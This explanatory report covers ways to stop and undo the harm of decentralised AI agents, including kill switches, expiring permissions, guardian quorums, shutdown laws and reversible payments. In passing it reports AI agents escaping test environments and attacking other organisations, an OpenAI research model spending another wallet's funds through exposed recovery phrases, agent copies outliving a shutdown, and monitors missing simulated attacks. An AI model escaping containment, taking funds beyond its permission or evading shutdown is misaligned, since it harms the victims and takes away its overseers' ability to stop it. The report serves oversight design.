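It usually makes sense to disable an agent's keys before shutting down the computer it runs on. If the computer is turned off first and a backup takes over with the same key, the payments continue. If the members keep the money in a smart-contract wallet that they can pause, one command blocks payments from every copy of the agent, including payments it has signed but not yet sent. The members can then look for the copies without losing more money. Large AI systems pose a similar problem because they run on many computers at once, so there is "no single plug to pull", as Axios puts it in *The scramble to build AI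 kill switches before disaster strikes*.

Stopping an agent halfway through a job can also cause harm. An agent that halts while paying 40 suppliers might leave 15 unpaid, and its replacement might pay the other 25 twice. Designers should therefore decide in advance what happens to unfinished work when an agent is stopped. For example, the wallet could reject new payments but keep a list of completed ones for whoever takes over.

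### Why a permanent stop is hard to prove

A developer at a decentralised cloud company told Hu and colleagues that it is very difficult to have a kill switch inside an enclave unless somebody builds one in. An enclave runs only the code it started with, so that code has to include a stop command and specify whose signature authorises it. Cutting the power would still stop the agent, but could lock up the treasury's money.

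The same developer said it is technically very difficult to prove that an agent has shut down irreversibly. An enclave can attest to the program it is running, but it can't prove that no other computer has a copy.

It is easier to prove that an agent has lost a particular power than to prove that every copy of it is gone. Anyone can check on the blockchain that the treasury's wallet no longer accepts the agent's key. That doesn't prove that the agent has stopped sending emails, so the members would need similar evidence from the email provider. By collecting such evidence for each power, they could eventually show that any remaining copies were harmless to them.

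### Comparing the mechanisms

The table compares six ways to stop an agent. They work best in combination, because each leaves something out.

| Mechanism | What it can stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Switch held by one party | Whatever that party controls | The holder may be dishonest, hacked or asleep |
| Revoked keys | Everything the copies do with those keys | The program keeps running and may have other keys |
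| Withdrawn model access | Every copy that uses that provider's model | No effect on downloaded models |
| Withdrawn computing | Programs on those machines | Copies elsewhere keep running |
| Automatic trigger | Any agent that meets a set condition | The condition may miss harm or stop a good agent |
| Expiring permission | Anything that requires current permission | Whoever blocks renewal can stop a good agent |

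A switch held by one party is the simplest and usually the fastest way to stop a running agent. It is more useful with several settings, because people hesitate to use a switch that stops everything. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. An operator could stop one suspicious request with little disruption and shut down the whole account only if the problem spread.

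### Automatic triggers

An automatic trigger works even if nobody is awake or trustworthy. Feldgoise and colleagues note that refineries and chemical plants already have safety systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous.

Spore.fun uses this approach for agents in enclaves. A developer told Hu and colleagues that if the total market value of an agent's token falls for two weeks, the agent's "health score" triggers a kill switch and the server stops running the agent. So an enclave can contain a kill switch that no person can trigger at will.

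However, a token's price is a poor measure of harm. An agent's token might rise because the agent is running a successful fraud, or fall because the agent is harmless but unpopular. Traders might also be able to shut down an agent by selling its token, or keep it running by buying more. The rule is also too slow to protect the treasury, because the agent could spend all of it before the two weeks were up, even with the hourly cap.

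The treasury's wallet could instead pause itself whenever the agent spent more than $30,000 in 24 hours. A fraud running at full speed would trigger the pause after about six hours, even on a Friday night. The rule would also stop the agent on days when legitimate spending was unusually high, so the members would need a quick way to restart it.

Software that looks for subtler misconduct is less dependable. Axios reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", but also that Anthropic's monitoring had mixed results in tests with 40 simulated attacks. Twenty of the attacks went undetected in all ten trials, and only eight were caught every time. Those results come from a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, so newer monitors may do better. Still, it seems sensible to use automatic triggers for clear limits and have people judge the rest.

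### Permission that expires unless somebody renews it

Most kill switches work only if somebody uses them, whereas permission that expires stops the agent unless somebody renews it. For example, the treasury's wallet could accept the agent's payments for only 24 hours after each signature from the members. If they stopped signing, the agent could make authorised payments for at most another 24 hours, however many copies of it were running.

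The wallet has to check whether the agent's permission has expired, because the agent could ignore the expiry. Even then, the agent could keep running and use any service that doesn't require the permission.

Under the treasury's hourly cap, the most the members could lose would be:

maximum loss = hourly cap × (hours to detect + hours until permission expires)

If they took six hours to detect the fraud and had renewed the agent's 24-hour permission just before detecting it, they could lose $5,000 × (6 + 24) = $150,000. With four-hour permission, the maximum loss would fall to $50,000. A manual stop that took four hours would result in the same loss, but someone would have to reach the agent or its computer.

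Shorter permission periods make accidental stops more common. If 1% of renewals failed because of outages or forgetfulness, renewing daily would interrupt the agent about four times a year, and renewing every four hours would interrupt it about 22 times.

Anyone who can block a renewal can also stop a good agent. An attacker could knock the members' computers offline, or a government could threaten whoever signs. This would inconvenience the treasury, but it could defeat the purpose of an agent that republishes banned documents. The treasury could reduce the disruption by letting its agent keep making small payments to approved suppliers for a week after its permission expires.

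The same idea could apply to computing. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that work only with a valid "operating license". The think tank said that versions of the technology exist but need stronger protection against tampering, and that countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate. Such chips could stop even a downloaded model running on them. But they would also give whoever issued the licences power over a great deal of harmless computing, which is a serious drawback for a way to stop the occasional bad agent.

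### Stopping sub-agents

With recursive shutdown, an agent that receives a stop order passes it to every sub-agent it has started, and they do the same. Each agent has to record its sub-agents when it starts them, because reconstructing the list in an emergency may be impossible.

Suppose an agent starts ten sub-agents, and each of those starts ten more. If each of the first ten has a 1% chance of failing to pass on the order, the chance that at least one fails is:

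1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

Each failure would leave ten sub-agents running. The operator could avoid relying on the chain by keeping its own list of every sub-agent and stopping them all directly. That list could reveal a lot about the user's work, but it needs only each sub-agent's identifier, location and end time, not its instructions.

A limited lifespan deals with any sub-agents that the stop order misses. If their permission to use tools and accounts expires after an hour, they lose access even if nobody finds them. No sub-agent should be able to give another a later end time than its own, or a series of one-hour agents could keep a task going indefinitely.

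Recursive shutdown becomes harder when other organisations run some of the sub-agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, distinguishes three settings, including singular and federated governance. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can act on the whole system. Under federated governance, several organisations share an environment with agreed rules. A stop order would then reach every sub-agent only if the rules required each organisation to carry out the others' orders.

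In open environments, agents meet through public infrastructure with no central authority. If the treasury agent hired a stranger's translation agent, the members could stop paying it and cut off its access to their documents, but they couldn't shut it down. Reid and colleagues conclude more generally that controls become harder for an organisation to apply from one setting to the next.

### Sharing the switch among guardians

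The treasury could appoint guardians to share control of the switch, rather than giving it to one person, as one of Hu and colleagues' interviewees suggested. The wallet's contract would store the guardians' public keys, count valid signatures on a freeze order, and pause payments once there were enough.

The members would have to choose a quorum high enough that a few dishonest guardians can't freeze a good agent, but low enough that the guardians can stop a bad one in time.

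Suppose there are seven guardians. Each has a 0.9 probability of being reachable in time and a 0.05 probability of being corrupt, and these probabilities are independent. The binomial formula gives the chance that at least *q* of the *n* guardians have a given property:

P(at least *q*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up for *k* = *q* to *n*

Here *p* is the probability for each guardian, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* guardians from *n*. Using *p* = 0.9 gives the chance that the group can act, and *p* = 0.05 gives the chance that corrupt guardians can abuse the power.

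| Quorum | Chance that enough guardians are reachable | Chance that enough guardians are corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.99% | 30% |
| 2 | Over 99.99% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 99.98% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 97.4% | Under 0.001% |
| 6 | 85% | Under 0.001% |
| 7 | 48% | Under 0.001% |

The first and last rows are easy to check. With a quorum of one, the power is safe only if all seven guardians are honest, so the chance of abuse is 1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.30. With a quorum of seven, the chance that every guardian is reachable, as required, is 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48.

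A quorum of four seems best here. Raising it to five makes abuse even rarer, but makes the group about ten times as likely to fail in an emergency. The three-of-five arrangement suggested earlier for the treasury would act 99.1% of the time, with a 0.12% chance of abuse, so the two extra guardians here make both failure and abuse less likely.

These figures assume that every reachable guardian will agree to a justified freeze. A corrupt guardian might refuse, perhaps because the fraudster has bribed them. If corrupt guardians always refused, each guardian would help with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and a quorum of four would act 98.9% of the time.

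The best quorum also depends on what the guardians can do. A wrongful freeze delays some payments, so two or three guardians might be enough to order a freeze. If the guardians could also move the money, a corrupt quorum could steal it, so the members should require more signatures.

The guardians could also renew the agent's expiring permission. If four of the seven had to sign each day's renewal, too few would be reachable about 0.3% of the time, which would interrupt the agent roughly once a year. Four guardians would have to refuse to block a renewal, but if six signatures were required, any two could block it.

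### When guardians fail together

The calculation holds only if guardians fail independently. But they may all use the same messaging app, sleep in the same time zone or keep their keys on the same type of device. One outage could then make all seven unreachable, and one security flaw could expose every key.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that an outage cuts off everyone. The chance that a quorum of four can act falls to:

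0.95 × 99.7% ≈ 94.7%

The group would fail in about one emergency in 19 instead of one in 370. Adding more guardians who relied on the same app would barely help, because the 5% risk would remain.

Corruption can spread in the same way. If there were a 1% chance that an employer or government could control all seven guardians, the chance of abuse with a quorum of four would rise from 0.02% to about 1%. In the extreme case where the guardians always failed together, seven would be no better than one, because a quorum of any size would act 90% of the time and be open to abuse 5% of the time.

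The treasury should therefore choose guardians who have different employers, live in different countries and use different equipment. It should also hold unannounced drills to see how many guardians respond within four hours, and whether those who miss the deadline have something in common. The figure of 0.9 is only an illustration, and the true figure could be much lower on a public holiday.

### Limiting the guardians' power

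Corrupt guardians can do less damage if a freeze ends automatically. For example, two guardians could freeze the treasury for 24 hours, but extending the freeze could require four. Two guardians could then respond quickly to a suspected fraud, and two corrupt ones could cause only a day's delay.

The contract would also have to stop the same two signers from freezing it again the next day. It could require four signatures for any further freeze within a month, but this would make it harder to respond if a real fraud followed a false alarm.

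If a freeze expires automatically, the agent starts again when the guardians fail to extend it, even if the freeze was justified. The alternative is to make the agent's permission to run expire, so that it stops unless someone renews it. The treasury can probably tolerate late payments better than stolen money, so expiring permission would be safer there. For a medical agent that orders urgent supplies, an accidental stop might be worse than an accidental restart.

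A public record of every freeze would help members judge whether the guardians use their power fairly. The contract can automatically record the time and signatures, and the guardians can add their reasons. Publishing the guardians' names would expose them to bribes and threats, so they could sign under pseudonyms that only an independent auditor can match to real people. They might also wait a week or two before publishing their reasons, because publishing immediately could reveal to a fraudster what the guardians know.

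Whether an agent with guardians is still decentralised depends on the definition. If the definition requires only that no single party can shut the agent down, a quorum of four independent guardians satisfies it. A quorum of four who all work for the same company does not, since the company could tell them what to do. Allen and colleagues' definition is stricter because it also rules out meaningful control by a small cluster of entities. Seven people are a small cluster, but it is debatable whether the power to pause payments for a day counts as meaningful control.

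Guardians who can only pause payments suit the treasury, but anyone who wants an agent that no group can ever stop would have to reject any guardians.

### California's proposals

On 18 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to recommend new AI safety rules. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that the order revived the idea of a mandatory kill switch, which was part of a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. He changed his position amid public alarm about AI, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and attacked other organisations.

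The order binds only the state's own agencies. They had until 16 November to recommend how to require a kill switch, but the order did not itself require one, as CBS News noted in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

The recommendations released on 18 November would require companies to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) says the state could use this power when a company refused to contain a dangerous system itself. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they could shut their models down, and would have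 to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days.

These proposals would bind AI companies only if the legislature turned them into law. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work on "real shutdown authority" with legislators, who can introduce bills from 7 December.

A company could comply by showing that it can turn off its own servers. Turning them off would stop a treasury agent that relied on the company's hosted model, but not a private assistant running on a copy of the model that its user had already downloaded.

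### The bills in Congress

Congress is considering several kill-switch bills. Feldgoise and colleagues point to S. 5417 in the Senate, a bill from Representative Kean, and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the last of these as H.R. 9917 on 23 July.

As Lieu's office published it, the AI Kill Switch Act would bind a company that meets three conditions:

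- It operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing, or a product that includes one.
- It offers the system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

These companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order proportionate action after determining that a serious incident had occurred. Serious incidents would include unintended behaviour that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million of damage, and a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator had not intended. A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

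The bill leaves out most of the agents in the bottom-right cell of the table in the first section. The private assistant's user earns nothing from the model, and an exemption covers personal, academic and other non-commercial use. The treasury's members earn less than $500 million, so the bill doesn't cover them either. If their agent used a hosted model from a large company, the Secretary could order that company to suspend the agent's account. If the agent ran an open-weight model on a stranger's computer, there might be no covered company to order.

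The position of companies that release open-weight models is less clear, because a download might not count as "something similar" to a hosted service. Even if it did, a company could not end access to copies that people already had, and a strict rule might discourage it from releasing models at all. The Secretary would have to update the definitions every year, taking into account how companies make their models' parameters available, so whether a download counts could change without a new law.

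Rep. Ted Lieu's argument for passing the bill this year concerns hosted models. *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes him saying that "advanced closed-weight models" are already hacking other companies. Starting with those models is reasonable because their owners can stop them.

However, the bill may not cover incidents like the one at Hugging Face. It excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was testing its agents when they attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion applied. The better reading may be that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents escaped, because the test was no longer controlled, but it would be safer to state this in the bill.

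Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act assumes that people can define a system's boundaries when they deploy it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each participant has a clear role. They conclude that regulators who check on agents only intermittently lack suitable tools to intervene. Decentralisation makes intervention even harder, because it can be hard to find anyone who operates the agent.

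### Objections to shutdown laws

Businesses worry about losing a model they depend on. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised this concern about the AI Kill Switch Act. If the government shut down a popular model because one agent had gone wrong, hospitals and banks using it for other purposes could suffer too.

The bill partly addresses this by requiring the Secretary to consider responses such as slowing a model, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. These measures work best if customers have tested their backups. An agent designed for one model may behave differently with another, so switching for the first time during an emergency could cause new mistakes.

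Critics may also fear that a government would use the power for political reasons. Under the bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could then go to a federal appeals court, but the order would have no automatic end date.

Keeping an order in force during an appeal makes sense, because a dangerous agent could do great damage in five days. But this is a weak reason for letting the order last indefinitely. An order that expired after a week unless a court renewed it would still allow a quick response, and would prevent a government from keeping a service closed simply by doing nothing. The bill requires a report to Congress on every order, explaining the decision and naming the company, but it exempts companies' non-public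 information from freedom of information laws, so the public might learn much less than Congress.

Another objection is that shutdown laws do not affect the agents that are hardest to control. This is true of unmodified open-weight models on private computers, but other agents depend on companies, and laws that apply to those companies could stop more of these agents than the word "decentralised" suggests. Legislators could also require anyone who launches an agent that controls other people's money to appoint guardians. That requirement would have bound the treasury's members, but not someone who launched an agent anonymously.

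Such a law would also have to protect the guardians. A developer told Hu and colleagues that their team had not launched a token, but was still legally responsible for the agent because it controlled whether the agent stayed running. If controlling an off switch makes people liable for everything an agent does, they have a strong reason to build agents without one. Guardians should be liable for abusing their power or ignoring clear warnings, but not for bad payments the agent makes before they can reasonably stop it.

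## Undoing harm after an agent has acted

Once the treasury agent has paid a fraudster, the members need someone who can reverse the payment, because stopping the agent doesn't bring the money back. Some other kinds of harm can't be reversed by anyone, however centralised the system is.

### Which harms somebody can reverse

| Harm | Who could reverse it in a centralised system | Who could reverse it in a decentralised system |
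|---|---|---|
| Payment to a fraudster | The bank, if the money is still within reach | The recipient, a stablecoin's issuer, or enough of the network's participants acting together |
| Deleted file | The operator or storage company, from a backup | Anyone who kept a copy |
| Published statement | The platform can take it down, but not from readers' screenshots | Each website can remove its own copy, but nobody can easily remove one from a blockchain |
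| Leaked personal data | Nobody | Nobody |
| Physical injury | Nobody | Nobody |

Decentralisation matters most for payments, because nothing readily replaces a bank's authority to reverse them. Recovering a deleted file depends mainly on whether a copy exists. The private assistant's user should therefore keep a backup that the assistant can't reach, so that it can't delete both copies by mistake.

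### How rollback works

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) uses the word "rollbacks" for tools that void or undo an agent's actions, and calls for a way for people to request them. For example, if a hijacked agent sent messages designed to hijack other agents, whoever ran the messaging channel could delete the messages before they spread further. Two people could also let their agents trade on the condition that an independent monitor could cancel the deal if one agent had manipulated the other.

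*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes rollback as returning the agent to a checkpoint, a saved copy of its earlier state, and taking a compensating action for each effect the agent has already had elsewhere. If the agent has booked a hotel, the compensating action is to cancel the booking, although the hotel may keep a fee.

A partial repair can cause further harm if it leaves the agent's memory wrong or incomplete. Suppose a forged invoice has led the treasury agent to record a fraudster as a trusted supplier. If the members recover the payment but leave that record in place, the agent may pay the fraudster again. If they restore yesterday's memory without adding today's genuine payments, it may pay honest suppliers twice.

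*Safe to Resume?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that removes malware from a software project, scans the project and records that it is clean. If a rollback restores the infected files but keeps the record of the scan, the agent may release the malware as verified software. *AgentRewind* (2026) tries to prevent such mismatches by restoring the agent's context and its environment together. It also keeps information from the failed attempt for the agent's next attempt.

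Few systems have a rollback mechanism. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found one in only 27 of 435 works. Yet in a 2026 business survey cited in *Safe to Resume?*, 79% of respondents had reversed something an agent did. Companies probably do much of this by hand or with ordinary backups.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing the recovery procedure in advance and identifying irreversible actions before release so that designers can control them more strictly. Under that rule, the private assistant could reorganise files freely but would need its user's approval to send an attachment to a stranger.

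### Making payments reversible

Escrow makes a payment reversible by having a third party or a smart contract hold the buyer's money until the buyer confirms delivery. If the buyer and seller disagree, an arbiter decides. Delayed settlement lets the sender cancel a payment within a fixed period, such as the treasury's 12-hour time lock.

A third option is to deliver the money immediately but let a victim dispute the transfer afterwards. Wang, Wang and Boneh (2022), in *ERC-20R and ERC-721R*, proposed tokens that work this way on Ethereum, with a dispute period of, say, four days:

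1. The victim sends a smart contract a request to freeze the tokens, with evidence and a deposit.
2. The contract randomly selects judges from a large pool, perhaps 12 of them. They take at most a day or two to decide whether to freeze the tokens. If they refuse, the victim loses the deposit.
3. Both sides present evidence in a trial that may last weeks or months.
4. The contract either returns the tokens to the victim or releases them to whoever held them.

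The freeze has to follow stolen tokens into other accounts, because a thief can move them within seconds. Suppose a thief steals 100 tokens, keeps 50 and sends 25 to each of two other accounts. The contract would freeze 50 in the thief's account and 25 in each of the others. If the thief still had all 100, the contract would freeze tokens only in the thief's account.

The judges protect honest recipients. An earlier proposal let senders recall their money at any time within 30 days, so a customer could pay for a service and take the money back on day 28.

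Victims have less than four days to report a theft, because the freeze must also happen within the dispute period. If the judges need two days, the victim has to report it within two days. The treasury's members would miss that deadline if they took 60 hours to notice a fraud that began on a Friday evening.

Each arrangement costs honest users something:

| Arrangement | Cost in speed | Cost in certainty |
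|---|---|---|
| Escrow | The seller waits for the buyer's confirmation or the arbiter's decision | Either side could lose a dispute unfairly |
| Delayed settlement | Every recipient waits for the delay to end | The sender may cancel before then |
| Reversible token | The recipient may wait four days to exchange it for an ordinary token | A theft by an earlier holder could lead to a freeze |

People could exchange two reversible tokens immediately, because if one transfer were reversed, the other party could ask to reverse the matching one. But someone offering ordinary cryptocurrency in exchange for reversible tokens would want to wait until the dispute period was over. *R-Pool and Settlement Markets for Recoverable ERC-20R Tokens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) suggested that recipients could avoid the wait by selling recently transferred tokens to investors at a discount that reflected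 the risk of reversal. A token with a 40% chance of reversal might sell for 60% of its normal price. On the same basis, a supplier with $5,000 in tokens and a 1% risk would give up about $50, before other fees.

Businesses may resist reversible payments even when their customers want them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that online merchants would struggle to predict demand if agents' orders were undone at widely varying rates. It suggests that governments could intervene if the benefits were large enough, as the US did by giving consumers the right to dispute fraudulent card payments.

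### When a blockchain's participants undo a theft

Even an ordinary blockchain payment can be reversed if enough people agree. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), a law firm's briefing, recounts the best-known example. In June 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, a venture capital fund on Ethereum, and took about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency. The stolen ether was then worth $50 million to $60 million, about a third of the fund.

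Some of Ethereum's participants agreed to change the blockchain's record to move the stolen ether without the thief's private key. Others refused because they believed the record should be permanent, and the blockchain split in two. The version that reversed the theft is today's Ethereum. The opponents' version, Ethereum Classic, has never had the same following.

A small group with emergency powers can act without splitting the network. On 18 April 2026, attackers took about $292 million from Kelp DAO, a cryptocurrency service, and moved part of it, 30,766 ether, to Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum. Arbitrum has a Security Council of 12 members, and any nine can change its core contracts. According to The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*, the council froze the ether, then worth over $71 million, on the night of 20 April, after receiving information from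 law enforcement.

The Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains how the council temporarily changed the contract that passes messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum, so that it could send a transaction as if it were the thief. The transaction moved the ether to an address from which only Arbitrum's governance process can release it. The council then restored the original contract in the same operation.

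Most of those who replied to the announcement approved, but several were uneasy. One warned that the council had shown it could impersonate any address, and called its power "effectively unlimited". Another objected that there were no published criteria for using that power. The council used its powers again within seven months to recover $30 million linked to a hack of Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, as Brooks (2026) described in *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*.

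The freeze secured about a quarter of what Kelp had lost, but returning the money was much slower. Arbitrum's token holders voted 90.96% in favour of giving it to a relief fund for the victims, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). People with unpaid US court judgments against North Korea also claimed the ether, because investigators suspected North Korean hackers of the theft. Even without that dispute, the remaining governance steps would have taken about 35 days, according to Bankless. The Defiant reported that a court later allowed a vote on moving the ether while the competing claims continued.

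Some networks have instead erased part of their history. In *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*, Daodu (2026) reports that validators on the Cronos blockchain discarded 11,000 blocks after a theft on 30 August. This undid nearly two hours of everybody's transactions, so a shop that had shipped goods during that time could have lost its payment. Daodu argues that Bitcoin and Ethereum could not do the same.

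These cases show that accounts on at least some blockchains can be frozen, although Marino and Juels claim they never can. But the victim of an ordinary fraud still has little hope of recovering the money. Radar Digital's *Blockaid identifies US$ 287 million in stolen cryptocurrencies* (2026) describes a security company's study of 60 attacks in which thieves stole $1.18 billion and victims got back only 0.8%. The thieves moved the funds in a median of 17 minutes, whereas Arbitrum's council took two days to act.

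Collective intervention suits large thefts because it takes a lot of work. A member of Arbitrum's council described "countless hours of debates" before the freeze, and few people would put in that much time over the $100,000 that AIxbt sent to an attacker. The theft also has to be obvious. Anyone could see that Kelp's attackers had created unbacked tokens, but the treasury agent's payment to a fraudster would look much like its other payments.

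The clearest recent case of an AI agent taking cryptocurrency was far too small to attract such a response. *OpenAI Agent Used Another Wallet’s Sepolia Test Funds* (Jones, 2026) describes an OpenAI research model that ran out of money, found publicly exposed recovery phrases (the lists of words that restore access to a wallet), and spent another wallet's funds. This happened on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum whose coins are not meant to have value. If an agent took a few hundred dollars of real money this way, the owner would probably have to bear the loss.

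Attackers can also turn collective powers against the people those powers are meant to protect. White, in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*, reported that an attacker spent $20,200 on voting tokens and won control of two applications holding $9.5 million. Validators paused a connected blockchain, Cosmos Hub, for about 24 hours and moved 1.73 million of its coins out of the attacker's wallet, but $1.8 million was already gone. In April 2026, thieves tricked members of the trading platform Drift's security council into signing away administrative control, then took about $285 million in 12 minutes.

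### Private payments and leaked data

Stolen money is harder to recover when payments are private, because someone has to trace it. The reversible tokens proposed in 2022 rely on a public record of every transfer. If a thief put $50,000 into a mixer holding $1 million of other people's money, the token contract could freeze $50,000 in the mixer, but honest users might then be unable to withdraw all their funds. If the blockchain itself hid amounts and recipients, the contract couldn't identify which accounts to freeze.

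Anonymity also removes a reason to return the money voluntarily. In *Near Intents exploited for $3.8 million, recovers all assets*, White described a service that told a thief it had identified them. The thief returned everything the next day. A private payment system could preserve some of this pressure by letting an independent adjudicator decrypt disputed transactions, much as an adjudicator could reveal the identity behind an agent owner's pseudonym.

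Better records do little to undo a data leak. If the private assistant sends its user's medical history to a stranger, the user can ask the stranger to delete it but can't check that they have. The user could replace a leaked password or bank card, but not a diagnosis. A record of who received the history may help the user sue the stranger or warn others, but the stranger will still know what it contained.

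Safety is also a strong reason to protect privacy, because agents and the people who oversee them can't leak data they never had. An operator that logs every medical conversation to catch mistakes creates a second copy that could leak.

Overseers should therefore treat the two kinds of information differently. A record of who received each payment, how much and on whose approval makes fraud easier to reverse and reveals relatively little. The full text of a medical conversation reveals far more and can't help anyone undo a leak. The agent's own access also affects how much an attacker can steal. If the private assistant could read only the last 30 days of email instead of ten years, an attacker who tricked it could steal less than 1% as much, assuming the user received email at a steady rate.

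### Erasing personal data from a blockchain

The GDPR gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data in some circumstances, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data for their original purpose. Erasing data is very difficult on a public blockchain, whose records are meant to be permanent.

Suppose the treasury agent publishes its invoices on the blockchain so that anyone can check its spending, and one invoice includes a freelance translator's name and home address. If the translator later asks for the address to be erased, the members can't erase it. Persuading the validators to rewind the blockchain would undo everybody else's payments too, and people could still keep old copies.

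The members could avoid the problem by keeping invoices on an ordinary computer and publishing only a hash of each one. An auditor who received an invoice could check that it matched the hash, and the members could delete the invoice when they no longer needed it.

The hash alone may still give information away if the original is easy to guess. There are only 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer could hash them all and look for a match. To prevent this, the members could add a long random number to each invoice before hashing it, keep that number secret, and delete it along with the invoice.

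Publishing encrypted invoices and later destroying the key would be riskier. Anyone who had copied the key or eventually broke the encryption could read the invoices, and nobody could take them down.

These precautions don't hide the payments themselves. If someone connects the translator's name with a blockchain address, they can see every payment to that address, including those from other clients. Using a new address for each client would help.

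The members should still keep each invoice until it is too late to dispute the payment, in case it turns out to be forged and they need it as evidence.

### Compensation when nobody can reverse the harm

When nobody can reverse a harm, the victim may still receive money. After the Kelp theft, other cryptocurrency projects and their founders set up a relief fund called DeFi United. By 30 April it had secured more than $300 million, slightly more than the thieves took. For Drift's victims, the stablecoin company Tether committed $127.5 million towards a recovery pool linked to future revenue. Travers Smith explains that victims were to receive tokens representing their claims.

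Victims of smaller frauds can't rely on such generosity. The theft from Kelp threatened other businesses, so they had their own reasons to contribute. It left the lending service Aave, for example, with as much as $230 million in bad debt. If the treasury agent cheated one buyer out of $5,000, nobody else's business would be at risk.

A reserve would be more dependable. Suppose 20 treasuries each have a 5% chance per year of losing $50,000 to a misbehaving agent. If each pays $5,000 into a shared fund, the fund starts the year with $100,000, enough to cover two losses. If the losses are independent, there is about a 7.5% chance of three or more, which the fund could not fully cover.

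But the losses may not be independent. If all 20 agents use the same model, one kind of forged invoice could fool all of them in the same week, and the fund would have $100,000 to cover $1 million of losses. An insurer would face the same problem on a larger scale, so it should limit how many of its customers depend on any one model, or hold a much larger reserve.

Easy compensation can also make people careless. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that rollbacks would give developers and users less reason to supervise their agents if someone else bore the cost of mistakes. It suggests remedies such as insurance premiums and deductibles (the part of a loss that the customer pays). With a $5,000 deductible, the treasury's members would still have a reason to watch for fraud.

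Privacy makes insurance claims harder to check. A dishonest member could forge an invoice, have the agent pay the member's own second wallet, and then claim that a stranger had tricked the agent. If the agent ran in an enclave and kept no log, the insurer might be unable to tell this fraud from a real theft. With the encrypted log suggested earlier, the members could give the insurer only the entries about the disputed payment. An insurer might also charge less if the wallet had a spending cap, because the cap would limit how much it could have to pay.
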